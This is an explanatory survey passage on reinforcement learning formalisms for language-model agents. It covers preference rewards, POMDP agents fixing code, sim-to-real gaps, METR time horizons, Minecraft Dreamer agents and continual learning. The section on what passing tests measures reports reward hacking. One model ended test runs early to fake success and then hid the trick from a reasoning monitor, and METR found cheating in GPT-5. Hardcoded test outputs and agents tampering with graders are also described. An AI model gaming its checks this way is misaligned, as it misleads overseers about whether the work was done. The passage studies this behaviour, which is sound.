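A lead of 2 points means that about 88% of judgements should favour $a$. The score then serves as the reward.

The reward assumption fits this setting less well, because the score is a second network's estimate of human judgement, learned from a limited set of answers. Training moves the model towards whatever scores well, including answers that the second network overrates. Yang and colleagues review research which found that optimising such a score improves true quality at first and later reduces it.

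Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model before this training:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.69 for an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as before. Because the penalty depends on the policy, the same answer gets a lower reward as the model becomes more likely to give it. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, the reward depends only on states and actions. Some developers also correct the preference model's errors by retraining it along with the policy, which makes the reward non-stationary.

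Using a single score for each answer also assumes that people's preferences are consistent. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, because such preferences violate the transitivity axiom behind the reward hypothesis. Annotators also often disagree about creative writing, and a single score hides that disagreement. A method called PURM instead learns a range of scores for each answer, which shows developers where the preference model's scores are uncertain.

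## A language-model agent working on a computer

When a language model runs commands, edits files or sends requests to other programs, its actions change a machine, and the machine's responses affect what the model should do next. The software around the model carries out its commands and adds the results to the text the model reads.

### One bug, turn by turn

Suppose a company's expense program adds up refunds wrongly, and the agent's instruction is to fix it. The state is everything on the machine that could affect the outcome, including thousands of files, the versions of installed libraries and the contents of a database. At first the agent receives only the instruction and a list of tools. An episode might go like this:

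1. The agent searches the files for "refund" and receives nine matching lines from three files.
2. It opens the most likely file and receives the text.
3. It runs the project's 40 tests. One fails, because a purchase of 100 with a refund of 20 came to 120 instead of 80.
4. It changes a plus sign to a minus sign and runs the tests again. All 40 pass.
5. It writes a short message to say that the bug is fixed, which ends the episode.
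6. A separate program runs further tests that the agent has not seen. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, describe this kind of task as a POMDP whose state has two parts:

$$s_t = (s_t^E,\ s_t^H)$$

The environment part $s_t^E$ contains databases, files and tools, and $s_t^H$ is the history of the interaction. The agent learns about $s_t^E$ only through the results of its commands. In the example, the wrong sign was in the state from the start, and the agent's first three actions only gathered information. An agent that saw the full state, as in an MDP, would not have needed those actions.

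### One step or many

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts training an agent with training a model that answers once. It calls the single-answer case a degenerate MDP, because the whole answer counts as one action and the episode then ends.

| | Answering once | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | $s_t$, which changes during the episode |
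| Observation | The whole state | $o_t = O(s_t)$, usually part of the state |
| Action | A text | A text or a structured action, such as a tool call |
| Transition | Always to the end | $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ |
| Reward | $r(a)$, once | One amount for finishing the task, others for progress, otherwise 0 |
| Objective | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\big]$, with $0<\gamma<1$ |

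The middle column agrees with Samineni and colleagues, who argue that a model answering a question faces a contextual bandit. Their argument does not carry over to agents, because an agent writes only part of its episode. If $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, the probability of an episode $\tau$ is

$$\Pr(\tau) = \Pr(o_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

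The model controls $\pi$, and the machine determines the other factors. If the episode were treated as one action, that action would have to be a complete plan with a response to every output the machine might produce.

The training method can still be much the same. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the machine's terms do not depend on the model's weights. Developers can therefore adjust the probabilities of the agent's tokens and leave out the machine's text. Li and colleagues use a relative of GRPO with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so their learning rule still assigns credit to the episode as a whole.

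The survey's version is too simple in two ways. It has the agent choose its action from the current observation alone, but "40 tests passed" is useless to an agent that no longer has the instruction. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the policy depend on the whole history $h_t$. The survey also assumes that only structured actions, not plain text, change the environment. That is true of private reasoning, but a message to a user can change what the user does next.

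### A context that fills up

The agent's memory is its context window, the limited amount of text that the model can read at once. Most agents call tools one at a time, and the software appends every command and every result to the context. After $T$ turns its length is

$$|s_T^H| = |s_0^H| + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(|a_t| + |o_{t+1}|\big)$$

If the instruction is 1,000 tokens long and each turn adds a 200-token command and a 3,000-token result, the context reaches 129,000 tokens after 40 turns. Models tend to get worse at using a context as it fills with raw output, a problem Li and colleagues call context rot.

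They had the agent write short programs instead. A program calls several tools, keeps the results in variables and prints only what the agent asks for. If the printed output averages 300 tokens, the same 40 turns total 21,000 tokens.

To test this, Li and colleagues roughly doubled the data on the machine three times while keeping the instructions and tools the same. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called tools one at a time, it solved 95% of the smallest tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 42% of the largest. When it wrote programs, it solved more than 90% at every size by the same measure. The comparison is biased towards programs, because the researchers had kept only tasks that this model could solve at least once in eight attempts by writing programs. LOCA-bench, a separate benchmark that some of the same researchers helped to build, provides somewhat better evidence. With 64,000 tokens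 of data on the machine, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write programs solved 30.7% of tasks, while other trained models of similar size, which called tools directly, solved none.

### Actions that the agent writes itself

Atari has 18 joystick events, and even AlphaStar's $10^{26}$ actions follow from a fixed interface. An agent that can write programs has no comparable list of actions. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* that a fixed list restricts what such an agent can plan, and that nobody could write a complete list for open-ended work. They describe a framework in which the agent writes programs as needed and keeps them for later use.

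The formal model can accommodate an agent that writes its own tools. The vocabulary of tokens never changes, so the set of texts the agent can write is fixed, but the effect of a text can change. For example, the command to run a script called "check_refunds" produces an error before the agent has written the script, and checks a thousand records afterwards. The script is part of the state, so writing it changes the state but not the rules that link state, action and result.

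A designer can't inspect the possible effects of the agent's commands in advance, as the designers of a game interface can. For example, when GPT-6 Astra tried to use a human-written bot in StarCraft II, it took an action that nobody had listed. One remedy is a filter that checks each command before the machine carries it out, like the safety layer on Loon's balloons. However, the filter's designers have to write rules for commands they may never have seen.

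Writing programs also helps only after training. Li and colleagues found that untrained models often did worst when they had to write programs. After training, models that used only programs did better than models that could mix programs with direct calls. The program-only models also did better than models trained on direct calls when both had to call tools directly, so their advantage did not come only from familiarity with one interface.

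### Sandboxes reset, live accounts do not

Agents usually practise in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system that developers can restore at any time. Li and colleagues trained for 150 rounds, with 32 tasks in each round and 16 attempts at each task. That makes

$$150 \times 32 \times 16 = 76{,}800$$

episodes. Before each one, a program rebuilt the database and the files, so all 16 attempts at a task began in the same state.

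These sandboxes were built mostly by language models. The models invented the user's request, filled a database and a folder of files, and wrote the tools, a checking program and a solution. If the solution failed the check, an automatic repair loop revised the task until it passed. Another agent then looked for inconsistencies. The process produced 215 tasks, each in four sizes. Skills learned in these artificial sandboxes carried over to more realistic ones. Training on the tasks raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on MCPMark, a benchmark that uses software such as the note-taking service Notion, from 3.2% to 29.7%.

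An agent trained the same way on a live expense account would file tens of thousands of claims, and it could not unsend any emails to colleagues. A deployed agent also starts each task from whatever state the last one left behind, which violates the assumption that episodes are independent.

Errors are also harder to handle there. Suppose the agent submits a claim for $80 and the connection times out. With probability $q$, the server recorded the claim before the connection failed. Submitting it again creates a duplicate with probability $q$, and giving up leaves the employee unpaid with probability $1-q$. A careful agent first checks whether the claim is on the list, which takes one more action.

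Zhou and colleagues' benchmark simulates timeouts by intercepting the agent's first call and returning an error in place of the result. The agent gets full credit if it then calls the correct tool again. Retrying immediately is always a good response in this test, so an agent trained on such a score could learn to do the same elsewhere and create a duplicate payment when the first one had gone through.

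### Tools, websites and users that change

Unlike the rules of Go, a website's layout can change overnight. Zhou and colleagues collected reports of real failures from the developers and users of agent software. In one, the available tools changed without warning during a session. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent's software froze. A popular software library set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait indefinitely for a slow tool. These cases break the assumptions of a fixed action set, an orderly exchange of turns, and stationary rules.

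Zhou and colleagues treat the user's intention as part of the hidden state, but that intention may change once the user sees a first draft. Repeated use may also shift what people want, as it can with recommender systems.

A designer can restore a stationary model by adding the website's current version and the user's current intention to the hidden state. The agent then has to work out which version it is facing. This helps only if training includes versions similar to the ones the agent will meet, and training cannot include next year's website because it does not exist yet.

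### Four gaps between training and deployment

Robotics researchers have long dealt with policies that work in simulation and fail on a real machine. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) divides the causes into differences in observation, action, transition and reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the same division to language-model agents. They define the gap for a policy $\pi$ as

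$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ is its score in the training environment and $\psi_r$ its score on the same measure in the real one.

- **Observation.** Training instructions are clean, while real ones contain typing errors, irrelevant text or another language.
- **Action.** The tools in training are clearly different from one another, while real tools overlap.
- **Transition.** Simulated tools respond correctly every time, while real ones time out or return half an answer.
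- **Reward.** Training rewards a correct result, while a company also pays for time and for each use of a tool.

Liu and colleagues give test results for one of the four, using requests in several languages. The tools required values in a fixed form, usually English. Models often understood a request and chose the right tool, but the call failed because they copied a value in the user's language. The table gives the percentage of errors.

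| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

All five models made more errors in Chinese than in Igbo, a language with far less text to learn from. If poor understanding had caused the errors, the models would have made more of them in Igbo, so the result supports the explanation that the models copied values.

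Zhou and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Liu's, tested all four gaps. They took 199 short tasks from existing benchmarks, altered them in 22 ways and ran 21 models on them. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the test, solved 70.9% of the unaltered tasks.

| Gap | Alteration | Typical fall | Fall for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
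| Observation | Typing errors, rewording | Under 5 | 4.9 |
| Action | Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 | 15.7 |
| Transition | An error after the first tool call | About 30 | 27.6 |
| Reward | Misleading names or descriptions of a tool's cost and speed | About 40 | 32.6 |

Zhou and colleagues found a small effect when they altered observations with typing errors and rewording, which leave the values in English. The effect was larger for Chinese and Hindi, so the size of an observation gap depends heavily on what differs.

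The label "reward" is also debatable. These tests kept the scoring the same and changed the text that the agent read about each tool. Models often picked a tool whose name suggested speed even though its description gave a higher cost. In the formal model, misleading text is a fault in the observation. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the reward gap that Liu and colleagues describe, where the training reward leaves out a real cost.

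Larger models did not reliably handle errors better. In one family, performance fell by 30 points after transition errors for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 40 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. All these models are much weaker than the best agents of late 2026, and the tasks were short, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current agents fail.

Domain randomization, a standard remedy in robotics, varies the training environment so widely that the real one looks like another variation. Loon did this with simulated winds. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with altered observations, tools and descriptions. Its score fell 33 points on the reward tests, compared with 45 for the same model trained on clean tasks. After transition errors, its score fell 23 points rather than 32, although training had included no such errors. Failures in which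 the model gave up without another call dropped from 380 to about 240, while failures from a wrong second call rose slightly, so the model had apparently learned to keep trying.

### Memory files, helpers and the grader

Many agents keep notes in a file so that they can continue after the context window fills up or a new session begins. By Sutton and Barto's convention, the file belongs to the environment if other programs or people can change it. But the agent uses it as memory, much as the robot in the corridor could use its own posture. The variables in Li and colleagues' programs are similar. The agent creates and relies on them, but they are stored in the sandbox, and the agent sees their contents only if it prints them.

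If an agent's notes carry over from one task to the next, so do any mistakes in them, and the episodes are no longer independent. The designer can make them independent again by deleting the notes between tasks, which also loses everything useful in them, or can treat the whole sequence of tasks as one long episode.

An agent may also start helper agents, for example to search different folders at the same time. If a helper is a fixed model, the main agent can treat it like any other tool. If the helper is a copy that trains along with the main agent, its behaviour changes during training, so the environment is no longer stationary, as with the five heroes in Dota 2. A designer could instead describe all the copies as a single agent with one reward, without changing the programs the machine runs.

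The position of the grader matters more, because the reward has to stay outside the agent's control. No move in Go can alter the scoring program, but an agent on a computer has tools for changing files and processes, including the test files and the process that runs them. Li and colleagues therefore use a sandbox that keeps the agent from reading the checking program or the reference solution. The separation between agent and grader depends on access rights, and a mistake in setting them can let the agent read or change the grader.

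### What passing the tests measures

Even a well-protected test measures only part of what people want. In the expense example, the agent could make the program return 80 whenever it receives the exact purchase and refund in the failing test. The visible tests would pass, but the bug would remain. The hidden tests would probably catch this, but they might not detect a repair that makes the program slow or hard to read. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks. Their reasons included poor code quality and broken conventions.

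Training makes the difference between the test and the goal more important. Suppose honest work passes the tests in 60% of episodes and a trick passes them every time. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 1, so the trick is the best policy in the POMDP as its designers wrote it. A learning algorithm that learns the trick has worked correctly, as it did when simulated cars avoided a penalty by driving around the stop line.

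Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI documented such a case in 2025. During training on programming tasks, one of their reasoning models found that it could end the test run early and have the grading software record a success. It used this trick on many tasks instead of solving them. The researchers noticed because the model often described the plan in its written reasoning, which a second model was checking. When they penalized this kind of reasoning, the model learned to use such tricks without mentioning them. The penalty had the same weakness as the tests, since it depended on what the model wrote rather than what it did.

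METR, an outside research organisation, found similar behaviour in a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-5. In 2025 it had an AI system review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*. An evaluator that counts only passed tests would overestimate such a model, so the same flaw can distort both training and evaluation.

### How long a task agents can finish

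With this many mismatches, one might expect agents to do badly outside simple exercises. METR's measurements show rapid progress instead. For each task, METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs. It then fits a curve to a model's results:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which it succeeds half of the time. A ten-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

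*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

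The exact time horizon is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results with different assumptions about human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

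A success rate of 50% is also too low for much real work. If each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success, a model with a 27-hour horizon reaches 80% success (odds of four to one) only on tasks of about 7 hours ($27/4$) or less.

The agent-environment model fits METR's checkable tasks because they have complete instructions, a machine that can be reset and a result that a program can grade. Results on other work are weaker. OpenAI said its agents finished 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on such work, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a larger difference at 80% success, with horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks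 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of this difference probably comes from the misfit. Developers can train agents by trial and error only where they can score the result, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. But the two kinds of task differ in other ways. A colleague's request often relies on unstated knowledge, staff may hand over tasks they expect to be difficult, and the standard for success is different. Naam also compares measured horizons with extrapolated ones. None of these figures isolates the effect of a missing checker or reset.

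METR's harder-to-score tasks show more directly how models do on work without a checker. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its researchers judge the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements may be true, since a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one METR would use, but they leave the models' level of skill unclear.

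The improvement on such tasks suggests that skills learned with a checker carry over, at least partly, to tasks without one. Agents have therefore become useful on real computers despite the model's poor fit there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its agents can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still decide which questions to pursue, which results to trust and whether to release a system. The outcomes of these decisions may take months to appear, and nobody can rerun the episode, so the usual way of training agents has little feedback to use.

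## Minecraft and learning that does not end

A research task at a company eventually ends, even if nobody can rerun it, but a Minecraft player can stay in the same world for years. In this video game, players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and build things, with no set goal. Researchers turn it into a standard reinforcement learning task by picking one thing to do, usually finding a diamond. Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining them requires an iron pickaxe. To make one, a player first needs a stone pickaxe, which requires a wooden one. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

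### Twelve rewards on the way to a diamond

The best-known version of the task comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, who used it to test a learning algorithm called Dreamer, or DreamerV3. They made these choices:

| Part of the model | In the diamond task |
|---|---|
| Episode | Up to 36,000 steps (30 minutes) in a new random world, or until the player dies |
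| Observation | An image of 64 by 64 pixels, the number held of each of over 400 items, the highest number held so far, the item in hand, health, hunger and breath |
| Actions | A list of 25, covering movement, camera, mining and crafting |
| Reward | 1 for the first of each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, and 0.01 for each heart of health regained or −0.01 for each one lost |

The observation includes the highest number of each item held so far because each item earns a reward only once. Without this number, an agent that has no memory and has used up its only log could not tell whether another log would earn a reward.

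The action list removes two difficulties that human players face. Crafting an item takes one action instead of a series of mouse movements in a menu. Blocks also break within a few steps, whereas in the ordinary game a player may have to hold the mouse button down for hundreds. If an untrained agent chose among 25 actions at random, the chance that it would hold the button for 400 steps is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{25}\right)^{400} \approx 10^{-559}$$

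so it would never break its first block. Hafner and colleagues argue that holding a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting problem. They also fixed faults in the older software they built on. One of these ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond and received the reward.

Dreamer learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow an action. It then improves its policy on sequences of 16 predicted steps, and a second network estimates the rewards beyond them. The discount rate is 0.997, so a diamond 20 minutes (24,000 steps) away counts for $0.997^{24000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-32}$, of its value. The agent therefore depends on rewards for the eleven earlier items, much as OpenAI Five depended on rewards for gold and towers.

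All ten of Dreamer's training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at normal speed. Dreamer used no human examples, and the three other algorithms in the comparison found no diamonds. But *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reports diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. The average return was 9.1 out of about 12, compared with 7.1 for the best alternative.

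### Learning the game from recordings

A later agent, Dreamer 4, uses the mouse and keyboard and sees larger images, but it gets no separate list of items. At each step it can press any combination of 23 keys and buttons and make one of 121 mouse movements, which gives $2^{23} \times 121$, or about a billion, possible actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game. They had robots in mind, for which trial and error can be unsafe.

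Training has three stages:

1. The world model learns from the recordings to predict the next image from earlier images and actions.
2. The network also learns to predict the players' actions and rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. Labels in the recordings show when a player completed one.
3. The policy practises inside the world model, which also predicts the rewards. A penalty keeps it close to the human players' behaviour.

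The recordings solve the problem of holding down the mouse button because they show people doing it. The designers also supply the long-term plan, a fixed list of 25 instructions that sets the agent's next task during tests, from "mine 10 logs" to "mine diamonds".

The table shows how many of 1,000 hour-long episodes reached each item, as a percentage.

| Item | Imitation only | After practice in the world model |
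|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Practice in the world model clearly helped with the later items, although 0.7% is only seven episodes. This figure is not comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4% because the actions, episode length and training data all differ.

Dreamer 4 practised in a world model that only approximates Minecraft. The model's memory covers 9.6 seconds, so if the agent turns away from a wall for a minute, the wall may be gone when it turns back, which would not happen in the game. Items in the inventory also sometimes change without cause.

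### What the diamond task leaves out

An agent that has collected all 12 items has nothing left to gain except hearts, and anything it has built disappears when the episode ends. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that Minecraft allows many other tasks and call the diamond a first step. According to Scientific American (2025), the computer scientist Jeff Clune considers killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome creature, an even bigger target. That task would be harder but would still have a fixed end.

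Nobody has written a reward for playing Minecraft well. One player builds a cathedral, another explores caves, and both may change their plans after an hour, so they lack the settled preferences that the reward axioms assume. The Dreamer 4 paper lists the automatic discovery of goals as future work.

### Learning without a final answer

Some researchers think the standard assumptions themselves are the obstacle. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to treating learning as the search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. An MDP encourages this view because it always has at least one best policy that never needs to change. They want researchers to also study agents that keep adapting, and to treat MDPs and solvable tasks as important special cases. They leave open how to measure an agent's progress when there is no solution to compare it with.

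Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose an answer. Continual reinforcement learning is the study of agents that never stop learning, and Bowling and Elelimy argue that four foundations of the field work against it:

| Standard foundation | Why it does not suit endless learning | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | It usually comes with the assumption that the agent can return to earlier states | History process |
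| A finished policy or value function as the goal | A best fixed policy would make further learning pointless | Behaviour in response to experience |
| Expected return as the measure | Estimating it requires restarting the world many times | Hindsight rationality |
| Benchmarks with episodes | They favour agents that converge on one policy | Benchmarks without resets or a clear Markov state |

The four support one another. A researcher who wants a finished policy needs an MDP in which a best policy exists, a benchmark where agents can find it, and repeated episodes to measure how good it is. Bowling and Elelimy count Atari, Go and the Loon balloon among the successes built on all four. They say new benchmarks are needed but do not describe any.

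In a history process, the probabilities of the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far, and no situation has to happen twice.

If the world has no regularity, nobody can guarantee in advance that an agent will do well. Bowling and Elelimy therefore judge the agent in hindsight, as researchers do with bandit problems in which an opponent may set the rewards. In those problems, researchers can still prove that an algorithm will do nearly as well as if it had always made the same best choice.

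### Measuring regret

After every step, the agent is in a new "world", meaning the same environment continued from the history $h_t$. A learning rule $\sigma$ chooses the agent's policy from its history. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to those policies, for example "always use policy $\pi$ instead". The agent's regret for not making that change, averaged over $T$ steps, is

$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \phi(\sigma), h_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \sigma, h_t\Big]\right)$$

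The first term is the reward the agent would receive from that point with the deviation, and the second is the reward it would receive without it. $H$ is a horizon long enough that later rewards are negligible. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches zero in every environment.

Suppose an agent digs in one of two tunnels at each step, and each piece of ore gives a reward of 1. The left tunnel yields ore for the first 40 steps, and after that only the right one does. For simplicity, let $\gamma = 0$, so that only the next reward counts.

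An agent that learned to dig on the left and then stopped learning has earned 40 after 100 steps. Always digging on the right would have earned 60, so the agent's regret is $(60-40)/100 = 0.2$. If the ore stays on the right, this regret approaches 1. An agent that keeps learning and needs five steps to notice the change earns 95. Its regret relative to always digging on the right is $(60-95)/100 = -0.35$, meaning it did better than that policy.

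How strong the test is depends on which deviations it includes. If the ore switched sides every 50 steps, each fixed policy would collect half the ore in the long run, and so would the agent that stopped learning. That agent would have no regret in this environment, though it would fail in the first one.

### Two objections answered and one conceded

An agent never observes what it would have earned with a different policy. Bowling and Elelimy reply that it can estimate this if its choices are random enough. If the agent digs on the right 10% of the time and the other policy always digs there, the agent multiplies each reward from the right by ten and leaves out rewards from the left. For a single step, this estimate is correct on average.

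The measure is based on what the agent would gain by switching to a different policy at each point it actually reached. It doesn't account for the different worlds the agent would have reached by following that policy earlier. Bowling and Elelimy consider this a strength, because researchers can then use the measure without knowing about worlds the agent never reached. They note that researchers already make a similar choice when they evaluate one policy on data from another.

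They concede that, because of this choice, the measure does not rank agents. For example, an agent that earns 1 per step in the open could fall at its first step into a pit with no way out and no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying out would have been worth about 10, so the first world contributes a regret of 10. In every later world the agent is already in the pit, where no policy earns anything, so the regret is zero. The average regret after $T$ steps is $10/T$, which is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 1,000.

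An agent that stays out of the pit and always earns 0.9 when it could earn 1 has a return of 9 instead of 10, so its regret stays at 1. The agent in the pit has far less regret, even though it earns nothing. Bowling and Elelimy accept that two agents with different histories face different worlds, so comparing their regrets may mean little. They recommend the measure for judging whether one agent adapts well, and say that leaderboards may still need expected return.

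### A fixed world that seems to change

An agent can have reason to keep learning forever even in a world whose rules never change. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent. A world with fixed rules can therefore seem to the agent to change unpredictably.

Suppose that digging finds iron 30% of the time in the hills and 10% of the time in the desert, and that these rates never change. An agent spends long periods in each region but has room for only one number, its estimate $\hat p$ of the chance of finding iron. As it walks from the desert to the hills, the correct value of that number jumps from 0.1 to 0.3. The best fixed estimate, 0.2, is always off by 0.1. The agent can instead update its estimate after each dig:

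$$\hat p \leftarrow \hat p + 0.02\,(x - \hat p)$$

where $x$ is 1 if it found iron and 0 if not. After 100 digs in the new region, the average gap has shrunk from 0.2 to $0.2 \times 0.98^{100} \approx 0.03$, though chance adds some noise to any one estimate. Researchers call this tracking. An agent with room for two numbers, and a way to tell hills from desert, could learn both rates once and stop. Whether an environment seems stationary therefore depends partly on the size of the agent.

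This makes the argument sensitive to progress in computing, because a bigger network needs less tracking in the same world. Researchers have often modelled a big world by limiting the agent's memory or computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits are arbitrary and rule out the gains from larger models. It instead places the agent inside the environment, so that the world is always bigger than the agent.

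### An agent made from part of its world

One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet a suitable pattern of cells can carry out any computation. An agent in this world is a finite group of cells. Some hold its inputs, some its outputs, and the rest its internal state, which includes whatever it has learned. The agent's cells follow the same rule as the rest of the grid.

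In the standard model, the designer decides where the agent ends, but here the boundary depends on which cells affect which. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory interacting with a POMDP if, over some number of steps, its inputs are the only outside cells that affect its internal state. The standard model is therefore a special case, in which the environment has infinitely many possible states. The proof does not cover cases where other parts of the world can change the agent's internal state directly, as when another program on the same computer edits its memory.

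Such an agent has limited capacity however large it is, but this limit alone does not give it a reason to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues add an objective called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex, meaning that only a long program could reproduce it, but is much easier to predict given its past behaviour. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction errors are than those of a copy that has stopped learning.

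In the experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, had difficulty keeping this score up. Deep linear networks, which can represent only simple functions, kept it up better as they grew. This is evidence that standard networks have trouble learning indefinitely. It is weaker evidence that useful tasks require endless learning, because the objective penalises an agent that stops learning.

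### Practice when nobody resets the room

Robots provide more practical evidence about what happens without episodes. To practise closing a door, a robot needs an open door, so either a person opens it after every attempt or the robot has to learn to open it. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, describe the range between these cases with one number, $\varepsilon$:

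$$\tilde p(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(\cdot \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\,\rho(\cdot)$$

At each step, with probability $\varepsilon$, the environment resets to a starting state drawn from $\rho$. Ordinary benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, so their $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 to 0.001. If a person came to reset the environment every few hours or days, $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.00001 or less.

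They first trained SAC, the algorithm from the Atari experiments, on two simulated animals and made resets rarer, from every 1,000 steps to every 200,000. Performance fell sharply for both. A small change to how the algorithm estimates long-term value fixed the problem for a running cheetah, because it can practise running anywhere. The same change did not help a fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish had to leave the target before it could practise reaching it again.

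Sharma and colleagues then tested methods designed for rare resets on six simulated robot tasks. Resets came only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, while a comparison agent was reset about a thousand times as often. The table gives final scores for the three tasks that use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
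| Second policy that returns to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Second policy that seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Practice from gradually harder starting points | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary learning, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The special methods matched or beat training with frequent resets on the mug task and could match it on the door task, but they almost completely failed on the peg task. Frequent resets keep an agent near the starting point and the goal. Without them, the mug robot's gripper drifted into the corners of the table and the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to enter. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as pushing an object out of the arm's reach.

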